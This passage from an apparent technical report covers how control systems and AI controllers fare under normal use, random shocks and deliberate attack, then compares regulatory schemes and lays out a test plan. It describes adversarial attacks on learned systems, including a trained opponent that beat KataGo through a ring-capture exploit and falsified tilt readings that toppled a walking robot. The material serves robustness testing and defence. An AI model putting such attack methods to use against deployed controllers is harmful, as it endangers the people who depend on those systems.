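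Shi and colleagues also attacked a much better controller, one that rarely failed in the field and that a winning team had used in an underground robotics competition. Their opponent could give bad steering commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. In simulation, any two of these attacks together made the robot fall, but no single one did. The commands and the false tilt together also made the real robot fall, or would have if the researchers hadn't stopped it to protect the hardware.

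When the robot walked normally on a flat floor, its tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees. The errors used in the attack were no larger than this, but they were timed to do damage. The same attack failed when its errors were limited to 2 degrees.

### From normal operation to shocks and attacks

How well a system performs in normal operation is a poor guide to how well it handles even random shocks. Of the AI agents described earlier that attempted office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on unchanged tasks, but its score fell by almost half when the information was corrupted. Normal performance can be an even worse guide to how well a system withstands attacks, as in the game of Go.

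KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically against KataGo that beat it in more than 97 percent of games. The same opponent lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect.

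KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two new ones. One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. Each program then faced newly trained attackers. In the table, "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play better than humans.

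| Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

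The 27 percent comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The rows involve different attackers, so they don't show how any one attacker's success changes with deeper search. For example, the attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096.

The defences made attacks take more computation and stopped the ones that the programs had trained against. But the attacker with the 81 percent win rate needed less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and a human who understands one version can easily defend against the others. The attacker with the 91 percent win rate used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

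Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these programs train. They play against copies of themselves, so they rarely meet the strange positions that a bad but cunning opponent creates. In the terms used for other systems, those positions are almost absent from the operational profile.

These Go results are also old, and they don't show how a program from 2026 would fare. But recent work on other games found the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied group of opponents makes a program harder to exploit than training alone, but a specially trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every program tested. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-playing programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a trained exploiter. The size of that gap is uncertain because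 there was only one run per defence.

In a game, the opponent makes half the moves, which is far more access than most attackers have to a control system. The Go results therefore can't be used to estimate how often attacks on a cruise control would succeed. They do show that a system can perform excellently in everyday use and still lose almost every time to an opponent chosen to beat it.

### When a noise test predicts an attack

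There is also a mathematical case for a connection between noise and attacks. An alarm can work by multiplying each of $d$ readings by a fixed weight, adding the results and sounding if the total is above a threshold. Such an alarm is a *linear classifier*. A flat boundary in $d$-dimensional space separates the sets of readings that set it off from those that don't.

Suppose that the current readings lie at distance $r$ from the boundary. An attacker can change the answer with a change of length $r$ by heading straight for it. Random noise spreads over all $d$ directions, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length typically points towards or away from the boundary. To cross the boundary with any regularity, the noise therefore needs a length of about

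$$r\sqrt{d}.$$

More exactly, bell-curve noise of typical length $R$ changes the answer with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{R}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With 10,000 readings at distance 1 from the boundary, noise of length 100 changes the answer 16 percent of the time. Noise of length 20 does so about three times in 10 million, although it is still 20 times as long as the smallest successful attack.

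Alhussein Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this relation in *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise*, and showed that it also holds approximately for slightly curved boundaries. (Alhussein Fawzi is not the Fawzi who studied corrupted sensors.) They also showed that an attacker who can move only within $m$ randomly chosen dimensions needs a change of about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. With access to 100 dimensions out of 10,000, the attacker needs a change about 10 times as large as with access to all of them. An attacker who can choose which dimensions to control usually needs a smaller change.

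Testers can use the relation in reverse. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each reading causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The formula holds for the water tank because the tank's final level is a weighted sum of all the shocks. When the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the level ends more than 9.5 cm too high in about 17 of every million long runs. The formula converts that rate to a distance of 4.14. The square of that distance is about 17, which matches the energy of the lowest-energy attack found earlier.

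A tester can avoid waiting for such rare failures by making the shocks three times as large. About 8.4 percent of runs then end too high, and 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the distance with a standard error of about 4 percent. This works only while the valve stays within its limits.

The result also applies only to attacks with limited total energy. For pushes of limited size, a noise test would not reveal the large difference in worst-case gain between the two tank controllers.

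In neural networks, the boundary between correct and incorrect outputs can have any shape. But Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that image classifiers' mistakes under noise and under attack have the same cause. If a classifier gets a noticeable share of noisy images wrong, the region of errors is so large that most images must be close to some part of it.

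A theorem about the normal distribution shows that if noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate $\mu$, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds whatever the shape of the error region. For example, suppose that an image consists of 150,000 numbers and that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each causes errors 1 percent of the time. The noise typically moves an image a distance of about 39, but at least half of the noisy images are within about 0.23 of an error.

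The theorem shows that a measurable error rate under noise means there are errors nearby, but a very low rate doesn't prove that they are far away. A thin sliver of errors can lie right next to an input and take up so little space that noise almost never hits it. After 1,000 noisy runs without an error, a tester who assumes the boundary is flat could say that the nearest error is at least about $2.7\sigma$ away. Without that assumption, the tester can't give any minimum distance. The coordinated false meter readings in the power grid are an extreme case, since random errors almost never take that form.

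A noise test is therefore most informative about attacks when the system responds almost linearly, the noise enters everywhere an attacker could, and the noise is strong enough to cause some failures. The walking robot test did not meet the third condition, because none of the 1,000 random pushes made the robot fall. If Shi and colleagues had increased the force until the robot sometimes fell, they could at least have estimated a failure rate.

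### From attacks back to everyday performance

If an engineer proves that no disturbance in a set can cause a failure, then random shocks from that set can't cause one either. The earlier proof for the tank with a 12 cm limit therefore also covers 1 cm coin-toss shocks. Bell-curve shocks with a standard deviation of 1 cm fall outside the proof because they are sometimes much larger than 1 cm, and they put the level outside the limit in about one minute out of 6 million. If a search merely finds no failure, the engineer can't conclude that random shocks from the set will never cause one.

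A system can also avoid failure by doing its job badly, as a robot would if it avoided falls by staying still. Shi and colleagues warn that too many attacks during training can make a controller overcautious, so they used attacks in only 5 percent of the simulated runs when they retrained the better controller. A new opponent then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. On four kinds of terrain, its average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second, which they judged insignificant.

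However, protection against one attack may not extend to the next. In the experiment with the simple controller, the robot first trained against pushes that never came from one side. A new opponent that could push from either side made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing from the side it hadn't practised on.

One of the defences in Go came with weaker ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues found that the program with the vision transformer trained more slowly than the usual kind and played worse when both used the same amount of computation per move. But they argue that skill and robustness don't fundamentally conflict in Go, because a perfect player would beat both ordinary opponents and attackers. The weaker play therefore probably came from the type of network. Attackers still beat the program in most games.

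In the water tank, a change that reduces the largest possible error can improve or worsen everyday performance, depending on the sensor. Suppose the controller removes half of the measured error every minute instead of a tenth. Pushes of up to 1 cm can then cause an error of at most 2 cm, down from 10 cm. If everyday disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 cm and the sensor is accurate, the standard deviation of the everyday error also falls, from 0.13 to 0.07 cm. But if the sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the standard deviation of the everyday error rises from 0.18 to 0.30 cm, because the faster controller reacts more strongly to false readings.

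Another option is to leave the original controller alone and add a backup that takes over in danger. Xiong and colleagues trained a detector to recognise dangerous states and a second controller to lead the system out of them. They report greatly improved robustness without noticeable loss of performance. Such a design affects normal operation mainly through false alarms, since the original controller stays in control the rest of the time. Other defences reduce performance constantly. For instance, the secret nudges that exposed replayed readings in the tank raised its largest error in normal operation from 1 cm to 2.5 cm.

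### Which inferences hold

| Result | Inference | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Random shocks cause a failure | An attacker who can reproduce those shocks can cause it too | Yes |
| A proof rules out failure for every disturbance in a set | Random shocks from that set can't cause failure | Yes, if the model behind the proof is correct |
| Small everyday errors die out quickly | Errors from larger shocks will too | Only if the system stays close to linear |
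| Removing random parts does little harm | Removing chosen parts will do little harm | Only if all parts matter about equally |
| Noise causes failures at a known rate | The smallest successful attack has a certain energy | Only for a nearly linear system, with noise wherever the attacker has access |
| One system beats another under random shocks | It will also beat it under attack | Sometimes: nearly true for the ant robot, false for the hopper |
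| Designers add a defence against attacks | Everyday performance stays the same | Sometimes: true for the walking robot, false for the Go program with a different type of network |
| Everyday performance is excellent | The system withstands attacks | No: KataGo lost over 97% of games |
| Random shocks cause no failures | No attack of the same size will succeed | No: the walking robot survived 1,000 random trials and fell in every attack |
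| The system withstands known attacks | It withstands new ones | No: every defended Go program lost to new attackers |
| A search for attacks finds nothing | Failures are rare in use | No: the search may have missed them, and its runs don't follow the operational profile |

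## How existing rules sort scenarios

Passing a test in one category is often weak evidence of how a system will perform in another, so a regulator's choice of categories partly determines which weaknesses people look for. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, the North American standard for planning power grids, the international requirements for nuclear plants and the EU's AI Act use different criteria to sort the problems a system may face.

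| Scheme | What defines a category | What the system must do | Where deliberate attack comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU driving rules | The traffic situation, the vehicle's response, and whether a part has broken | Drive normally, avoid or soften collisions, or stop safely | A separate cybersecurity regulation |
| Grid planning standard | Which parts of the grid stop working, and how many | Stay stable; in the harsher categories, operators may cut off some customers | Mostly in separate security standards |
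| Nuclear plant states | Mainly how often engineers expect the state | Release almost nothing in frequent states, limit the harm in rare ones | A separate description of the attackers |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Whether the cause is a fault or an intruder | Be resilient to both, with no figures given | The same article |

### Driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a fully automated vehicle gets approval in the EU. Its scenarios lie within the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and times of day that the vehicle is built for. (The domain is like an operational profile without the probabilities.) In the original wording there are three kinds:

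- *Nominal* scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations in which the vehicle has no critical encounters with other traffic and operates normally.
- *Critical* scenarios are edge cases, such as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and situations that expose a weakness in the system's abilities, such as low sun dazzling a camera. They lead to emergency operation.
- *Failure* scenarios are those in which part of the vehicle or its driving system breaks. They lead to normal or emergency operation, depending on whether the vehicle keeps a minimum level of safety.

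"Failure" here means a broken part, whereas elsewhere in this report it means a violated requirement. A vehicle can go through a failure scenario without violating any requirement.

The definitions mix several criteria, and one criterion for a critical scenario is that it leads to emergency operation. The same event can therefore fall into different categories for different vehicles. If a child is standing between parked cars, a vehicle that slows down early may pass in normal operation, while one that detects the child late has to brake sharply. A tester who sorted the runs by what the vehicle did would count the second as a hard scenario, even though the vehicle's late detection caused the difficulty.

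In nominal scenarios, the vehicle must do all the driving, obey the traffic rules and anticipate what others will do. In critical scenarios, it must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. For example, when travelling at up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

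For another vehicle that cuts in, the requirement depends on the *time to collision*, the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The driverless vehicle must avoid a crash if this time is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the strongest braking, $\rho$ the delay before braking starts and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance, $v^2/2\beta$, divided by $v$. For a closing speed of 60 km/h, the Commission's values for an ordinary car ($\beta$ = 6 m/s², $\rho$ = 0.1 s, $\tau$ = 0.3 s) give a threshold of 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard, so its threshold is 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres.

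If someone cuts in closer than that, the Commission no longer assumes that the vehicle can avoid the crash. This is sensible for bad drivers, since no vehicle can avoid every collision, but a driver who wants a crash can cut in at 20 metres. The threshold in effect sets an attack budget, although nobody chose it with an attacker in mind.

In failure scenarios, the vehicle must diagnose its own faults. If it can no longer drive, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 metres.

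The Commission suggests limiting the overall risk to one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. The limit covers all categories together, so a vehicle that handles broken parts badly could still meet it if parts seldom break.

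*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended these rules. Among other changes, it removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle forum of UNECE, a UN regional commission, adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving, part of a forthcoming worldwide set of rules. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

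The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object. A notice from the UN (2026) dated 30 July gives them six months to do so. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected the regulation to take effect in about a month.

UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the new rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a vehicle to a published test, but much depends on whether the approval authority can spot a scenario that the manufacturer left out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a British note of 30 September 2026 identified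 requirements in the regulation with no specific provisions for assessing them.

The EU's three categories don't include attacks. The European Commission instead requires protection from unauthorised access in line with the older UN Regulation No. 155, and asks manufacturers for a separate cybersecurity approval number. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed guidance on the new worldwide rules, likewise ties the reporting of cybersecurity problems to Regulation 155 wherever that regulation applies.

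UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Someone who sticks tape on a road sign to fool a camera doesn't break into any component. A security team could reasonably treat that case as an attack or leave it to the people who write critical scenarios.

### Power grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. Its planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to simulate losses of equipment, called *contingencies*, and check how the grid performs. In version 5.1, the categories run from P0, in which everything works, to P7, with a further group of extreme events.

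| Category | What the planners simulate | May the plan rely on cutting off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | No loss | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer or similar part | No, with narrow exceptions |
| P2 | Other single events, such as a fault inside a circuit breaker | Depends mainly on the voltage |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, time to adjust the grid, then loss of another part | No, with narrow exceptions |
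| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that sticks | Depends mainly on the voltage |
| P5 | A fault, and protective equipment that doesn't respond | Depends mainly on the voltage |
| P6 | Loss of a line or similar part, time to adjust, then loss of another | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two lines on the same towers, or both halves of a direct-current link | Yes |
| Extreme | For example, loss of a whole substation or of two power stations | The standard sets no limit |

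"Other customers" are those who would still have power after the fault. If the only line to a village fails, the village loses power, which the standard allows. The last column covers disconnecting a second village to save the rest of the grid.

In categories P0 to P7, the grid must stay stable, and one outage must not set off a chain of others. If a simulation shows otherwise, planners have to draw up a plan to fix the problem. They also simulate the extreme events they expect to be worst. If outages spread in those simulations, planners only have to evaluate ways of making the event less likely or less harmful.

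This scheme grades severity much more finely than the driving rules, and it includes combinations of failures. P4 and P5 test how failures interact, because a stuck breaker does harm only when another fault requires it to open.

An event's category also depends on timing. If two lines fail an hour apart and operators adjust the grid in between, the event is P6 and the grid has to survive it. If the same two lines fail before operators can adjust anything, the event is extreme and there is no required result. This is reasonable for equipment that breaks independently, because two failures within minutes are much rarer than two within a day. But an attacker who can trip two lines can trip them in the same minute, and so can choose the category with the weaker requirement.

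The standard mentions attack once, in its list of extreme events, where "a successful cyber attack" is one possible cause of losing two power stations, along with wildfires and hurricanes. Planners simulate the loss without needing to know who caused it. This works well for attacks that switch equipment off, but it doesn't cover the false meter readings that Liu and colleagues studied, which leave all the equipment running and mislead the control room about the state of the grid.

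Other NERC standards deal with security. After rifle fire disabled 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, NERC added CIP-014, which covers physical attacks. It requires owners to identify and protect any of their substations whose loss in an attack could bring down a large part of the grid. This connects the two kinds of analysis, because owners use a grid simulation to decide where an attack would do the most damage.

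### Nuclear plants

*Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), the International Atomic Energy Agency's requirements for reactor design, groups the states of a plant mainly by how often engineers expect them to occur.

| Plant state | Example | What the design must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Running at full power | Stay within operating limits |
| Anticipated operational occurrence, expected at least once in the plant's life | The turbine trips | No significant damage to safety equipment, no accident |
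| Design basis accident | A large cooling pipe breaks | Safety systems keep any release of radioactivity within set limits |
| Design extension condition | All alternating-current power fails, or the core melts | Prevent a worse accident, or contain the consequences |

The rules allow a state to have serious consequences only if it is very rare, and they require frequent states to have almost none. Engineers choose the design extension conditions using judgement as well as frequency, because there are no good statistics on core meltdowns.

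The safety systems must also work if any single part of them fails at the same time. So a designer can't assume that everything else works when a pipe breaks, which is the assumption behind testing one fault per run.

A separate document, the *design basis threat*, covers deliberate attack. It describes the insiders and outsiders that a plant's security must withstand, including what they know, how they are armed and how they might proceed. A government writes this threat model, and operators must use it. In the American version, section 73.1 of the federal nuclear regulations, the attackers are well trained and willing to die. They may have help from an employee, enter at several points at once, combine an assault with a vehicle bomb or attack the plant's computers. The published text leaves out the exact numbers and weapons because they would help an attacker.

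The rules also set an upper limit on the threat operators must plan for. American operators don't have to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, because defending against one is left to the armed forces.

Frequency works well for equipment because engineers can count how often similar pumps have failed in similar plants, and the pumps don't react to the count. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years and that each of its two emergency generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these events are independent, the plant loses all three supplies once in

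$$20 \times 100 \times 100 = 200{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

Losing the power line and both generators is therefore classed among the rarest states, for which a design is permitted to allow the worst consequences. An intruder can cause the same loss in one night by disabling both generators and then cutting the line. The calculation is correct for independent faults but does not apply to an intruder, who chooses this combination because the plant copes with it worst.

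Defence also changes the frequency of attacks. Adding a third generator doesn't make the other two fail more often, but guarding the generator building may lead an intruder to attack the control cables instead. An attack rate measured before the guards arrived could be badly wrong afterwards.

Some attacks are so common and indiscriminate that they can be treated almost like random events. A grid company that suffers 40 copper thefts a year can reasonably expect about 40 next year if it doesn't change its fences. A government also has to judge what is plausible when it writes a design basis threat, because otherwise every plant would need military-scale defences. But this judgement sets limits on the attackers' abilities, and within those limits the plant has to withstand the worst plan, however unlikely it seems.

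### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. It could therefore cover an AI controller for a city's water tanks.

Article 15 covers faults and attacks separately. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, which providers can achieve through measures such as backups. It must also be resilient to unauthorised third parties who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article's examples include tampering with training data and feeding the system inputs designed to make it go wrong. The tape on the road sign would be such an input, but the Act mostly leaves vehicles to the vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

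Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise the article for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds. They say it leaves open what has to stay stable and against which disturbances. A filter meant to show children only harmless videos should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks some good videos. To catch most thieves, a shop may accept false alarms from a program that detects shoplifters. Two testers could apply the same noise to either program, measure different things and disagree about whether it was robust.

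A general definition of robustness doesn't help much. If it means that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, a controller that never moves its valve qualifies. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report that the EU's standards bodies have adopted, describes robustness as keeping up performance under any circumstances, which no control system can do. The water tank's valve, for example, moves at most 1 cm a minute, so no controller can offset a lasting inflow of 3 cm a minute.

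In late 2025, that report was the only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted. It covers only neural networks and surveys methods without saying which to use. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that a planned addition with tests and metrics would be detailed enough. They proposed general standards for shared terms, separate standards for each field, and a public collection of test methods that providers can add to.

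The criticism is fair of Article 15 itself, because a company that builds a pump controller can't tell from it whether the controller has to survive readings that arrive 15 minutes late. But a single law covering both recruitment software and water supplies could hardly include such a figure. The grid planners can write a precise table because they all deal with the same kinds of equipment, which supports the case for separate standards in each field. Those standards would still need updating, since a fixed list of attacks goes out of date much faster than a list of transformer failures.

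The high-risk duties for providers were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

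### What falls between the categories

There don't have to be three categories. The grid planners use eight plus a group of extreme events, the nuclear designers use four or five depending on how they count meltdowns, and Article 15 uses two. The driving rules have three, but they don't match normal operation, random shocks and attacks. A pedestrian stepping into the road could be part of normal operation in a city and still be a critical scenario. A broken camera is a failure scenario whether it broke at random or a tester searched for the worst moment to break it.

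The criterion for sorting scenarios matters more than the number of categories. Sorting by the part that breaks gives clear tests that anyone can repeat, but it leaves out timing unless someone adds it, as the grid planners did. Sorting by frequency directs money to the faults that people will actually encounter. Sorting by cause accounts for attackers, but operators often can't tell the cause while the system is running.

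It makes sense to cover attacks in a separate document because security needs different skills, parts of it have to stay secret, and the threats change faster than the machines. The main danger is that safety and security measures can undermine each other, which the international nuclear requirements prohibit. For example, a locked door that keeps an intruder out can also delay an operator who has to reach a valve during a fire.

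Compatible measures do not settle who tests a fault and an attack together. If a safety team tested the water tank only with a stuck sensor, and a security team tested it only with an intruder who drains it steadily, both could report a pass and miss the failure that the stuck sensor and the intruder cause together.

An intruder can exploit a sensor fault without causing it. Suppose the sensor sticks by itself on one day a year. An intruder who attacks on a random day has a 1 in 365 chance of finding it stuck, but one who can watch the readings can wait until they stop changing and attack then.

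## Combining the categories in one test plan

A single test plan can cover faults, attacks and combinations of the two, as long as it keeps the results for each category apart.

### The order of work

A test plan for a control system can follow these steps:

1. Write down the claims that the tests should support, with their conditions, such as "the level stays within 2 cm of its target in ordinary weather".
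2. List the layers. For each one, note what can fail there and who can reach it, including through maintenance ports and suppliers' remote connections.
3. Set a requirement for each category: full performance in normal operation, a bounded loss followed by recovery under shocks, and no catastrophic outcome under attack.
4. Put some scenarios aside and don't show them to the designers.
5. Run the baseline in normal operation. If the system fails here, repair it before going on.
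6. Inject shocks at one layer at a time, then at two layers at once.
7. Search for attacks, starting from the shocks that came closest to causing a failure.
8. Repair what failed and retest the new version, including on the scenarios kept back.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacking controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, uses a similar order. Testers record clean runs, set the attacker's aim, budget and timing, run the controller in closed loop under attack, and then summarise the results. They also check whether the controller recovers when an attack stops early.

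For the water tank with the simple controller, the three requirements might be:

- In normal operation, the error never exceeds 2 cm.
- Under shocks, the error never exceeds 9.5 cm, and it returns to within 1 cm no later than 30 minutes after the shock ends.
- Under attack, the tank never overflows. Its rim is 25 cm above the target level.

A requirement can also clash with the target the system is supposed to hold. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested an AI agent that supervises a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes the agent proposes purity targets. A safety program called a *gate* simulates the next 30 minutes on a copy of the plant and blocks any proposal that would break one of nine limits. An ordinary controller then adjusts the flows to reach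 the targets that pass.

The operator's target purity at the top of the column was 99 percent, which was also exactly one of the nine limits, so overshoots of less than 0.07 percentage points counted as violations. They caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions, and under one set of operating conditions the gate stopped all 50 runs at the first step. Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit, but hasn't tested this.

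### A budget of 10,000 runs

Suppose that the team can afford 10,000 simulated runs of the final version. One way to divide them is as follows.

| Part of the plan | Runs | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 3,000 | A failure rate below 0.1% |
| Single shocks: six layers, five sizes, 100 runs each | 3,000 | A failure rate below 3% for each layer and size |
| Paired shocks: 15 pairs of layers, 100 runs each | 1,500 | A failure rate below 3% for each pair |
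| Adversarial search | 2,500 | No failure rate |

The percentages are upper bounds on the failure rate per run, at 95 percent confidence, from the $3/n$ rule. If each run lasts an hour, a bound of 0.1 percent allows about one failure every six weeks.

The team can also pool the 3,000 single-shock runs. If they are all clean, the failure rate for an even mix of the 30 kinds of shock is below 0.1 percent. But the system could still fail almost 3 percent of the time under one kind and never under the other 29, so the pooled figure doesn't help a buyer who faces that kind every day.

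With 45 results for shocks and pairs, some will look good by luck. If the true failure rate were 3 percent in all 45, about two would still show no failures. To be 95 percent confident that all 45 bounds hold, the team has to raise each bound from 3 to about 6.6 percent.

Each layer has five sizes of shock, so testing all 25 combinations for every pair would take 37,500 runs. The plan instead uses one size per layer, the largest that the system survived when it was the only shock.

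The search results can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the runs are not a random sample of actual use. Researchers have studied the same problem in *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and build on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias* and propose estimators that account for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that the bias also prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach.

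*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the risk remaining after fuzzing is the chance that the same fuzzer, or an attacker with an equally powerful one, will find something new. Even a corrected estimate of that risk covers only failures that the fuzzer can produce. It can help a team decide when to stop searching, but it isn't the chance that the system will fail in use.

### Other ways to divide the runs

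Using all 10,000 runs for normal operation would lower that bound from 0.1 to 0.03 percent, but the team would learn nothing about shocks or attacks. For an emergency shutdown system, which does nothing on most days, nearly all the runs should trigger it. A controller on an open network needs a larger share of its runs for attacks than one in a locked room with no outside connection.

A team might also want to test three layers at once. NIST, the American standards institute, has collected data on how many conditions must coincide for software to fail. One or two conditions caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. That supports spending money on testing pairs, although NIST warns that pairs alone are not enough. According to NIST, several studies found that testing all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught.

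Six layers form 20 groups of three, so 100 runs for each group would take 2,000 runs. Taking those runs from normal operation would raise the bound there to 0.3 percent. Covering every combination of two or more layers would take 5,700 runs. But NIST's factors are things like individual settings and input values, and one layer can contain many of them, so even testing every combination of layers would be far from exhaustive.

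Testers could save runs by starting with the largest shock and skipping the smaller ones if the system passes. This works for the tank when the shocks all have the same shape, because smaller shocks then cause smaller errors. Skipping easier tests wouldn't be safe for many self-driving cars. Li and colleagues had eight autopilots merge, change lanes and cross junctions while another car approached. In some types of scenario, five of the eight passed a hard test but failed an easier one, in which the other cars left more room. These failures made up between 1.7 and 7.3 percent of the test cases in the scenario types affected.

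One of the autopilots also merged correctly ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when a second car followed at 45 metres. The second car shouldn't have mattered, since it was behind the first. A test plan for such a system needs mild scenarios, including ordinary driving, as well as severe ones.

The 2,500 search runs can go to one long search or several short ones. If a 500-run search has a 30 percent chance of finding a weakness and otherwise gets stuck, five such searches from unrelated starting points have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one. A single long search that gets stuck after 500 runs may waste the other 2,000.

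### Reporting the categories separately

The tank's equations show what this plan would find. Suppose that every shock lasts up to twenty minutes, and that the largest shocks are these:

- Plant: an extra 1 cm of water flows in every minute.
- Sensing: the level reading stays at its last value.
- Communication: no readings arrive, so the controller does nothing.
- Decision: the control program stops.
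- Actuation: the valve ignores commands.
- Supervision: someone enters a target 8 cm too high.

Starting from rest, the tank stays within its 9.5 cm limit when each of these is applied alone. The extra inflow raises the level by 8.8 cm, and the wrong target raises it by 7.0 cm. The other four have almost no effect over twenty minutes of ordinary conditions.

Six of the 15 pairs always cause a failure when both shocks start together. Five of them include the extra inflow, which raises the level by 20 cm when combined with any of the four faults that stop the correction, and by 15.8 cm when combined with the wrong target. The sixth pair is the wrong target and the stuck sensor. The controller keeps adding 0.8 cm a minute because the sensor reading doesn't rise with the water, and the level ends up 16 cm too high.

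An opponent can do still more damage with the same layers. Suppose the opponent can raise the tank's level by 1 cm a minute and overwrite the level reading. The opponent sets the reading to 10 cm below target instead of freezing it. The valve then opens fully and adds another 1 cm a minute, so the tank overflows in minute 13.

The team could report the results like this. The margins leave out the small effect of everyday disturbances during shocks.

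| Category | Source of disturbances | Budget | Failures | Smallest margin | Longest recovery | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Random, up to 0.1 cm a minute | 3,000 | 0 | At least 1 cm | None needed | Fewer than 0.1% of runs fail in these conditions |
| Single shocks | Six layers, five sizes | 3,000 | 0 | 0.7 cm | 21 minutes | Fewer than 3% of runs fail for each layer and size |
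| Paired shocks | Largest shocks at two layers | 1,500 | 600, all in six pairs | −10.5 cm | 32 minutes | More than 97% of runs fail for six pairs, fewer than 3% for the other nine |
| Attacks | Search that controls the inflow and the level reading | 2,500 | Yes | Overflow in minute 13 | Spilled water is lost | This opponent can cause an overflow |

A single score for the whole table would be meaningless. The tank passed 6,900 of 7,500 runs, or 92 percent, not counting the search. If the team had used the 1,500 paired runs to test normal operation instead, the same tank would have scored 100 percent. The team can't average the margins either, because each category has its own requirement.

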